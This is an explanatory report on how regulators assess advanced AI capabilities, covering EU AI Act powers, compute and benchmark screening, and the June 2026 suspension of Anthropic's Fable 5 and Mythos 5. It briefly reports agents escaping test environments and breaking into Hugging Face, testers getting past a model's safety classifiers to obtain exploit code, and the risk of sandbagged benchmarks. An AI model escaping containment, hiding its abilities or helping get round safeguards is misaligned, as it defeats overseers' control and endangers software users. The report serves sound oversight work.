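# Assessing advanced capabilities in AI systems: the evidence regulators need

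## What a regulator has to decide and what the terms mean

Capability assessment means finding out what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, how often it succeeds, and how much it adds to the tools and skills people already have. Developers do this before they release a model. Outside researchers and government institutes also test models, either before or after release. Public bodies use the findings to decide whether to examine a model further, restrict it, or leave it alone.

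A regulator's work tends to start with someone else's report. A developer announces that its new model found serious flaws in widely used software, a rival replies that older models can do the same, or a researcher posts a recording of a model doing something nobody had seen a model do. Sometimes regulators learn of an event from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner in charge of technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November 2026 that the Commission had learned of some AI incidents this way. In these incidents, models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, had escaped the closed environments where the companies were testing them. In the best-known case, more than 700 agents (running copies of a model that act through software tools) broke into Hugging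 Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Both companies had filed the incident reports that EU law requires, but Virkkunen said her staff still lacked an overall view, so the Commission asked the companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

An official with such a report knows that something happened, but usually doesn't know whether the model would do it again, whether a free tool could have done it, or how much work people put in beforehand. For example, an attack by 700 agents inside a developer's own test is weak evidence about what one person with an ordinary subscription could do.

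### The working vocabulary

A *model* is the core of an AI product. It is a very large set of numbers, fixed during training, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The *scaffold*, also called a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The same model performs differently in different scaffolds, much as an engine performs differently in different cars. When a company announces that its model did something, the model nearly always did it with the help of a scaffold.

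A *capability* is what a model can do on a stated kind of task, under stated conditions, at a stated success rate. The success rate matters most in practice. A club tennis player who once returned a professional's serve cannot do so reliably. An *advanced capability* is one that matches or exceeds those of the most advanced existing models, or one that gives users something that existing tools and people do not. This is a working term, and the laws described below use their own terms.

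A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which makes it possible to compare models. Similarly, the written part of a driving test gives every candidate comparable questions and the same pass mark, but a pass doesn't prove that the candidate can handle an icy road. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent example, DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre. DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which got roughly half the answers right; the best got about 67%. Scale kept the questions from the models beforehand because a model can memorise a widely circulated test. A *held-out task* is one that neither the model nor its developer has seen before the test.

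*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform at its best, through better prompts, added tools, more computing power or further training. A low score after little elicitation reflects the test setup as much as the model, so it shows little about what the model could do for someone who put in more effort.

The *baseline* is what people, existing tools or weaker models achieve on the same task without the model under assessment. A model's result shows an improvement only when compared with the baseline, just as a new thirty-minute route to work is an improvement only if the old one took longer.

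*Uplift* is the change in people's performance that access to the model causes, measured against that baseline. If four in ten of a home cook's loaves rise without a baking app and six in ten rise with it, the uplift is two loaves in ten. A professional baker whose loaves all rise anyway gets no uplift from the same app, so an uplift figure is meaningless unless we know whose performance it describes. Measuring uplift also requires testing people. Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the team wanted to learn how much uplift a novice can get from a language model, but a model's score on 600 questions only measures the model's answers. It doesn't show whether a novice could act on those answers or would have found them in a textbook.

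*Autonomy* is how much of a task the model completes without human choices, corrections or expert input. In AI demonstrations, people choose a promising target at the start and recognise the good result at the end. A description that omits these steps makes the system look more autonomous than it was.

### What the law asks public bodies to judge

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models (models competent at a wide range of tasks) that carry "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, as reprinted by Holistic AI, a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. A model also qualifies if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

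Under Article 3(64) of the Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose models so far, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111* repeats this definition in the Act's preamble. The definition compares a model only with other models, not with what a person could already do with ordinary software or a good library. A model that only matches the most advanced ones therefore qualifies, even if it makes nothing new possible. This seems a sensible way to decide which companies should take extra care, since a model that matches a dangerous one is also dangerous. It is much less useful to an official who wants to know what a particular model adds to what people can already do.

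The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating point operations, so a model can enter the class before anyone has tested what it does. A floating point operation is one elementary calculation, and 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. The count covers the main training run, the generation of artificial training data and later fine-tuning. Recital 111 describes this total only as an approximation of capability, and the Commission can amend the threshold and add benchmarks as algorithms and hardware improve.

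When the Commission designates a model by its own decision, it weighs the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Recital 111 gives examples: the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can access. Autonomy and tools affect what the model can do once someone has built a scaffold around it. The number of users measures reach, and a widely used model may matter to the public without being especially capable.

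Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules against providers of general-purpose models, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. Its powers run from paper to testing to restriction:

- Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may request the documentation that providers must keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request has to state its purpose and a deadline, and it has to mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
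- Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself, after consulting the board of member states. It may do so where the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
- Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request measures where "necessary and appropriate". It can ask for mitigation where an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.

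Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the AI Office's power to request information as the foundation of its other powers, because the Office cannot judge compliance without reliable facts about what a model can do and how its developer trained it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, has since added detail to the testing power. It lists the kinds of access that evaluators may demand: the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), the machines that host it, and any level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Whether an outside expert counts as independent depends partly on the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous twelve months.

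Where there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the same regulation lets the Commission act before it opens formal proceedings, even to keep a model off the market. To do this, the Commission needs a *prima facie* finding that the provider has infringed the Act. An official who wants to act on an alarming demonstration therefore has to connect it to a duty that the provider neglected, because the demonstration is not by itself an infringement.

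The AI Office began by sending formal requests for information in late August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two sets. In one set, on safety and security, the Office asked about independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The questions about escaped agents followed in November. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also preparing its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what providers tell it.

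**The United States.** The federal testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute, and the government recently renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Developers submit models to it voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic have done so for some time, and the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft in May 2026. Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026) noted that the details later disappeared from the department's website. CAISI can report its findings but cannot block a model's launch.

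Other officials cannot count on reading the centre's findings either, because it has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. Congress began asking why in August, according to an Associated Press story, versions of which ran as Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices, and critics fear that politics could shape or suppress the findings. The centre still produces technical work. It and two security agencies wrote ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident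 Response Practices* summarises.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a separate track for cyber capabilities. It directs several departments to develop a classified benchmarking process and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the defence department, makes that determination. Developers can then choose to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. It does not name CAISI, and it gives NIST's director only a consulting role.

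The order does not define "covered frontier model", as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out in July. It also warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The White House finished the voluntary framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. Because the benchmark is classified and the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot check a developer's statement that its model falls below the threshold. Outside the voluntary framework, the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

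The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests advanced models, often before release, with their developers' cooperation. Developers do not need its approval to put a model on the market. Its influence comes from what it learns and whom it tells, which can matter more than legal powers. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that in May 2026 AISI was the only public body in Europe that had tested Anthropic's Mythos model directly, while the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access. The Commission's enforcement powers were still three months away.

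### Turning a headline into a testable claim

All these bodies receive loosely worded claims, typically something like "The model can find software vulnerabilities." A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner did not intend, and finding one is useful to people who repair software and people who attack it. The claim as worded is almost impossible to refute, because it is true of a model that spots a planted error in a ten-line classroom exercise as well as one that can break into a bank's computer systems.

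Seven questions make the claim precise enough to fail. In the example below every figure is invented.

| Question | An answer for software vulnerabilities | What a blank can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Which system? | Model M, in the version released on 1 March, with its public safeguards on, in a scaffold that reads code and runs programs | A private version or special software that did much of the work |
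| Which task? | In each of 50 real programs with one unpublished flaw, find the flaw and produce an input that triggers it | Easy targets, or flaws the model met in training |
| Which user? | Computing graduates with no security training | A world-class specialist at the keyboard |
| What success rate? | At least 30 of the 50 programs, one attempt each, with at most two false alarms per program | Failed attempts that nobody counted |
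| What cost? | At most $200 per program attempted, failures included | A computing bill that only a large company could pay |
| How much human help? | The user starts the run and reads the report, with no hints and no picking among outputs | Experts who steered the search or sorted the results |
| Compared with what? | Similar graduates with free scanning tools, the same time and the same budget | Existing tools that do just as well |

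The claim can now turn out false in several informative ways. If the system finds 12 flaws, it misses the stated rate. If it finds 30 and the graduates with free tools find 29, it meets the rate, but the uplift is only one program in 50. If it finds 30 only after a specialist has thrown out hundreds of false alarms, the claim about human help is false.

The questions about the user and about human help are easy to confuse. The user is the person whose abilities are at issue, while human help covers everything people contributed, including the month an engineer at the developer spent adapting the scaffold to this one kind of program. A novice can run a system that took experts a month to prepare. Whether that worries a regulator depends on whether the novice can obtain the prepared system.

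The entry about safeguards also depends on the decision at hand. Models on public sale usually refuse some dangerous requests. Testers can leave these refusals in place to help assess what an ordinary customer can do today, or remove them to help assess what could be done by a thief who stole the model or a customer who found a way around the refusals. Both tests are legitimate, but a report that doesn't say which one the testers ran is hard to use for either purpose.

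### Five claims that sound alike

A single announcement can suggest any of five claims, each of which asks more of the evidence than the one before:

1. It happened once. The system found a real flaw in a real program.
2. It happens reliably. The system finds such flaws at a known rate across programs that nobody picked for their ease.
3. Existing tools cannot do it. Scanners, older models and people without the model do clearly worse with the same time and money.
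4. It needs no expert. Somebody without security training gets the result, and can tell that it is one.
5. It is affordable to the people of concern. The criminals, or the hospital technicians, whom the regulator has in mind could pay for it.

A verified example shows that something happened once. That can matter a great deal, because a flaw in a hospital's software needs repair however it was found. But one example gives little information about how often a system succeeds. If attempts are independent, a system with success rate *p* succeeds *n* times in a row with probability *pⁿ*. At the customary 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt is therefore consistent with any true rate from 5% upwards, and ten successes in ten attempts are still consistent with a rate of about 74%. These figures assume that the reporter disclosed every attempt. If a developer ran a hundred attempts and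 published the one that worked, the estimated success rate is about 1%.

A system with low reliability can still do harm. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts, each with probability *p* of succeeding, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a system that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. A 5% success rate is useless to a hospital that wants to rely on the system to check its software, but it may be enough for an attacker who needs only one way in, provided that trying again takes little effort or money and failed attempts go unnoticed.

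The claims about expertise and cost can depend on each other. If one attempt costs $40 and one in twenty succeeds, a success costs $800 on average, which a small criminal group could afford. The other nineteen attempts may each produce a plausible report of a flaw that does not exist. A user who can test the reports automatically pays little more than $800, but one who needs a specialist to spend a day on each report also pays for twenty days of skilled work. For that money, the user might have hired the specialist to look for the flaw directly.

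Each of the five claims needs its own evidence. A system can be cheap and easy to use, for example, without doing anything that a free scanner does not already do. Findings about cost or the baseline also need a date, because computing prices fall, developers release better scaffolds and existing tools improve. Similarly, according to Recital 111, a model's full range of capabilities may become clearer only after release, once other companies have begun to build on it.

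## Screening models by training compute and benchmark scores

No regulator can examine every model closely, because each examination takes specialists, computing time and the developer's cooperation. A *screen* is a quick test that picks out the models worth that effort. It is hard to predict how many models a screen will pick out. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) projected how many models would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by three dates up to August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007.

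Two cheap measures are available: how much computation the developer spent on training, and how the model scores on standard tests.

### Why regulators started with training compute

For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate of *training compute*, the number of calculations that training takes:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the model) in use at each step, and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Processing one token takes about two calculations per parameter, and adjusting the parameters afterwards takes about four more, so training takes about 6ND calculations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 calculations. A far more detailed calculation differs from this by only about 6%, according to Erben and colleagues. An official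 can also estimate training compute from the number of chips, the hours they ran and how busy they were. The two methods typically agree to within a factor of two, which is accurate enough for a threshold that changes by factors of ten.

An earlier paper of the same name, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), argued that compute was the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny. Heim also helped to write the 2025 study, so the two are not independent endorsements. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Outsiders can check the figure, for instance against the records of the company that rented out the chips. Compute also tracks the cost of training. Training at the 10^25 threshold costs very roughly $7 million, so the rule does not affect most small developers.

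Training compute is also a partial guide to ability. Among 231 language models, those with larger training runs were better at predicting text. The link is weaker for average scores across many tasks, and Erben and colleagues say compute does not reliably predict performance on any single task. A large training run is therefore a reason to expect a generally strong model, but it provides little evidence about whether that model can find software flaws.

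### Where compute misranks models

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed its predecessor GPT-4.5 on useful work such as coding and search. It probably used less training compute, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI estimated the figures because OpenAI has not disclosed them, and it counted only the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5.

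The reason is how developers divide their training budgets. *Pre-training* teaches a model to predict huge amounts of text, and *post-training* then improves it at particular kinds of work, such as reasoning through a problem in steps. Until recently, most language models got about 100 times more pre-training than post-training. Newer post-training methods let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

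Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough because it rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark. Estimates of *algorithmic efficiency*, the compute that better methods save, are uncertain in general. Erben and colleagues point out that testing them at the scale of the largest models is prohibitively expensive.

This matters very little for screening GPT-5 itself. A $22 million training run still costs about three times as much as 10^25 operations, so on these rough figures both models are above the EU's threshold, and a screen doesn't need to rank the models above it. It matters more for models closer to the threshold. A model that would once have needed 5 × 10^25 operations might now need 5 × 10^24, which would put it below the threshold with the same abilities.

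Training compute can also overstate a model's capabilities. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat the best models from Meta's rivals. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic, though this is one outsider's view of OpenAI's private judgement.

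Training compute also leaves out the computing power that people use to run a model. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing compute threshold attaches a duty to this run-time compute. It gives a hypothetical example of a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that compensates by using more compute at run time. Erben and colleagues reply that users spend this compute, so it falls outside a threshold for developers. That is a fair answer about who should carry the duty, but it doesn't help an official who needs to know what a well-funded user could get out of a small model.

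Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Cohere develops models and so has an interest in where the threshold is set, but Erben and colleagues accept much of its argument. They recommend using the threshold only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and raising it to 10^26 because the current one covers too many older models. An official who wants to cover every model at a fixed level of ability would instead have to lower the threshold as methods improve.

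### Combining benchmark scores into one number

Testing the model itself avoids some of these problems. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out a way to combine several benchmark scores into a single measure of general ability. It and the study by Erben and colleagues are among six studies by outside experts that the Joint Research Centre (2025), the European Commission's science service, published as a collection in October 2025. The studies give the experts' opinions, not the Commission's position.

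The regulator starts by choosing the benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues want tests that researchers widely accept, that measure general abilities or add a skill the others miss, and that leave the best models room to improve. The tests should also be public, so that developers can run them, and cheap, which they put at around $1,000 and three days of one person's work. They suggest six:

- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with ten options each.
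- GPQA-diamond has hard questions that can take a human expert more than 30 minutes.
- MATH level 5 is the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems.
- HumanEval has simple programming tasks.
- SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench test whether a model can work as an agent, on software and machine-learning projects. To save money, developers would run only part of each.

Everyone then has to run the tests the same way. For the question-and-answer tests, the model reasons step by step without seeing worked examples, and the tester averages three runs for most of these tests. For the agent tests, Hobbhahn and colleagues specify a few basic tools, because the scaffold affects the score.

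Scores might range from 70% to 90% on an easy benchmark and from 5% to 60% on a hard one, so the regulator *standardises* them by subtracting the benchmark's average score *m* and then dividing by its standard deviation *s*, a measure of how widely the models' scores spread. Each result shows how far a model is above or below average on that benchmark, in units that are comparable across benchmarks.

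*Principal components analysis* (PCA) then finds the weighted sum of these standardised scores on which the models differ most. This sum is the *first principal component*. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, the first component works as an overall score. For a model with raw scores *x* and weights *w*, it is

Score = Σ *w* × (*x* − *m*) / *s*

with one term for each benchmark. Finally, the regulator picks a reference model that should only just count as having high-impact capabilities. Its score becomes the threshold.

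### A small invented example

Suppose four models take three tests. The average scores are 70 for knowledge, 50 for maths and 60 for coding, and the standard deviations are 11.2, 22.4 and 11.2.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Coding | Standardised scores | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 80 | 65 | 1.34, 1.34, 0.45 | 1.83 |
| B | 75 | 40 | 75 | 0.45, −0.45, 1.34 | 0.77 |
| C | 65 | 60 | 55 | −0.45, 0.45, −0.45 | −0.29 |
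| D | 55 | 20 | 45 | −1.34, −1.34, −1.34 | −2.32 |

PCA gives weights of 0.64 for knowledge, 0.54 for maths and 0.54 for coding. Knowledge has the largest weight because it correlates most strongly with the other two. Model B's score is therefore 0.64 × 0.45 − 0.54 × 0.45 + 0.54 × 1.34, or 0.77. The first component accounts for 78% of the variation in the table, so one score summarises these models fairly well.

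Suppose B is the reference model and a new model E scores 70 for knowledge, 90 for maths and 50 for coding. E's first-component score is about 0.5, which is below the threshold, even though E is better at maths than any model in the table. Maths scores vary so much among these models that standardising shrinks E's lead. E's plain average is 70, well above B's 63. Both formulas are defensible, but E would be examined only if the screen used the plain average.

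Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simplified version close to the plain average, and think it would lose very little accuracy. That may well be right for their data, where the weights were almost equal, but it may not hold for a specialist model.

### What the trial run found

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried the method on 33 models and four of the benchmarks. They left out both agent tests, so the trial covered only question answering and short coding tasks, but many of the claims that alarm regulators concern agents that work for hours. The first component accounted for 69% of the variation. To score a model, the researchers wrote each benchmark result as a fraction between 0 and 1 and multiplied it by a weight: 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH level 5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. They then added the four products and subtracted 5.25. They arbitrarily chose OpenAI's GPT-4o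 as the reference, which put the threshold at 0.99, and nine models reached it.

The ranking changed little when the researchers altered the data. After they added random errors of about 2.5 percentage points to the scores, only 9 of the 528 pairs of models changed order. Removing MMLU-Pro reversed 23 pairs. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes.

But a regulator has to classify each model as above or below a threshold, and even when the ranking is stable, the classification of models near the threshold can still change. Mistral Large scored 0.94, so an extra 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond alone would have taken it past GPT-4o. By the published formula, random errors of 2.5 points would push it over a fixed threshold about one time in three. Models this close to the threshold need a second look whichever side they fall on.

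The trial also produced some plainly wrong scores. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, finished third from last because it kept running out of its allowed output length before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the table as a proof of concept. They also propose saving money by testing in stages and clearing any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro. R1 scored 49.9%, so a regulator who followed that rule would have cleared it at the first stage because of a faulty setup. Another entry gives the small, older Llama 2 7B 73.3% on MATH level 5, slightly more than OpenAI's o1-preview. Llama 2 7B got only 8.3% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would get about 10%. The maths figure is hard to believe, and it may be one of the missing entries that the researchers filled in by estimation. Somebody should read a sample of a model's answers before it is cleared on the basis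 of a low score.

It is also unclear whether one number can represent general ability. The *ADELE technical blog* reports that one analysis found three underlying factors, another found one, and Epoch AI found two. The blog attributes these differences mainly to changes in which models researchers compare, and to sets of benchmarks too narrow to represent the whole range of tasks.

Screening by compute and screening by benchmark scores can also give different results for the same model. Llama 3.1 405B is well above the EU's compute threshold, but its composite score of 0.52 is well below GPT-4o's.

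### When the legal bar moves

The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. They used GPT-4o as the reference for February 2025, but by July they considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic. Using o1-preview, an early version of o1, as the reference would reduce the number of qualifying models from nine to two, out of 33.

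The other seven models would leave the class without having become any less capable. This makes sense if the aim is to learn what the newest models can do. A relative bar works less well if the aim is to control a particular danger, because a model that could help someone attack a hospital network can still do so after better models appear, and may be easier to get by then. Abilities that appear in the most advanced models are likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A capability could therefore drop below the legal bar at about the time anyone can download it. One reason to be less worried, according to Erben and colleagues, is that society adapts and defenders get the same tools, but this has to be checked for each danger.

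The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale to compare models from different years, gives an idea of how quickly the best models improve. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives OpenAI's newer flagship a score of 167 in September 2026. If a regulator had covered only models within ten points of the best one, GPT-5 would have gone from the top of the covered group to outside it in about 13 months. A regulator concerned with a fixed level of danger can instead set the threshold at a fixed score.

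PCA can't determine how many models count as "the most advanced". Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest placing the threshold between the weakest model in that group and the strongest model outside it, but this requires choosing the group first, which they leave to the authority.

### Adding safety tests

Because strong general ability and danger are different things, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes two triggers for classifying a model as a systemic risk: its general capabilities and its tendency to cause specific harms. Safety benchmarks measure that tendency. AI Luminate, for example, tests whether a model resists requests for dangerous or illegal help across 12 kinds of hazard, and many models fail more than 10% of the time. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one AI system tries to persuade another to hand over money.

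Safety tests cost more, so Vanschoren divides the work into two tiers:

1. Every general-purpose model takes a cheap set of capability benchmarks. It also takes quick tests for manipulation and for loss of human control, such as simulated conversations with users.
2. Models above the capability threshold go on to targeted tests, for example on cyberattacks or on biological and chemical weapons.

A model meant for a high-risk use, such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, goes into the second tier whatever its capability score. Warning signs in the quick tests also count against exempting a model. This partly solves the problem with specialist models in the invented example. But it depends on knowing what the model is for, and a developer may not say, or may not foresee what its customers will do with it.

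Vanschoren accepts that safety benchmarks are immature and cover only some harms. Passing one may only show that the model's safeguards were on. Failing one is clearer evidence, but without a baseline it doesn't show that the model added anything.

### How benchmarks fail

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of extremely hard mathematics problems, became saturated in little more than a year. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had issued a corrected set of 43 problems in June.

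Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated once the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum. On a test of 43 problems, each problem is worth 2.3 points, so the test would count as saturated only when all three models had perfect scores, well after it had stopped being informative. The researchers acknowledge that HumanEval, which accounts for nearly a quarter of the weight in their trial, may already have been saturated in May 2025.

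Benchmark saturation has little effect on a fixed threshold, since strong models still pass it. It is a bigger problem for a threshold that rises over time, because the regulator can't set it above scores that are already at the maximum.

*Contamination* means that the test problems were in a model's training data, so its score partly reflects memory. The proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues carries some risk of contamination, because developers can only test their own models if the questions are public. It would forbid training on the test questions and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch violations. Hobbhahn and colleagues also suggest that the authority keep a set of hidden questions. This seems the stronger protection, since published answers can end up in training data from the internet without anyone intending it.

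Benchmark tests can also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model repairs a fault in real software and automatic checks determine whether the repair works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks. At least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct repairs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, so the other 362 probably have a lower error rate. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

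Faulty checks understate a model's ability, so a regulator may clear a model that needed examining. Contamination overstates it, which leads to an unnecessary examination. The two errors are unlikely to cancel out, because a model that has memorized the published repair can pass a faulty check that an equally able model fails.

### Using a rough screen well

A screen can be wrong fairly often and still save a great deal of work. For example, if 10 of 200 models deserve close examination and a screen selects 30 models, including 9 of those 10, the regulator does 30 examinations instead of 200. It does 21 of them unnecessarily and misses one model that deserved examination. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the missed model could do.

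It also depends on the regulator knowing that the screen missed a model. Second-stage examinations reveal only false alarms, so finding a miss requires examining models that the screen cleared. If officials pick 17 of the 170 cleared models at random, they have only a 10% chance of including the one dangerous model. The stability tests by Hobbhahn and colleagues don't reveal misses either, because a ranking can be perfectly stable and still put a dangerous model too low.

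Those 17 examinations would be better used on models that the screening is likely to have missed, such as those just below the threshold and those whose compute and benchmark scores don't match. Erben and colleagues recommend investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute, since its developer may have understated the figure. The developer may instead have found a more efficient method, which a regulator would also want to know about.

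It also makes sense to select a model if *either* its training compute or its benchmark score is high. This produces more false alarms, but each measure covers a weakness of the other. A developer can deliberately make a model do badly on a benchmark (*sandbagging*). Cutting training compute is a less attractive way to avoid attention, because it usually makes the product worse. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage sandbagging, since customers read the same scores. Reputation is less of a deterrent if the developer gives the regulator a different version from the one it sells, so officials should repeat some tests on the released model. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that if officials get a better result with the same method, it should replace the developer's figure.

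Erben and colleagues argue that the compute threshold need not be perfect, since the Commission may also use other evidence to classify a model that falls below it. A credible report that such a model has done something dangerous is therefore grounds for examining it, however low its benchmark scores. A high score doesn't show that a developer's particular claim is true.

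## Checking what a headline demonstration proves

In June 2026 the US government received a report that a new AI model could help with cyberattacks. It acted within about a day, and Anthropic's two newest models went offline around the world. Nobody disputes that the demonstration in the report was real, but there is disagreement about whether older models could have done the same.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

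Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to find and repair flaws in important software. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block any that could help an attacker. Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of this class were too good at hacking for public release without such protection, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*.

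Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week. Its researchers got past some of the safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. This account comes from people familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies also called officials.

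According to a source at Anthropic, at 1 pm on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. Officials, however, recall spending hours trying to persuade Anthropic to act. At 5:21 pm a letter arrived from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring Anthropic to have a licence before any foreign national, including its own staff, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone.

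The two sides described the evidence very differently. Officials told Fox Business that the testers had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic responded that evening with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which described "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" that it said other public models could also find. Anthropic didn't mention the exploit code until its later account.

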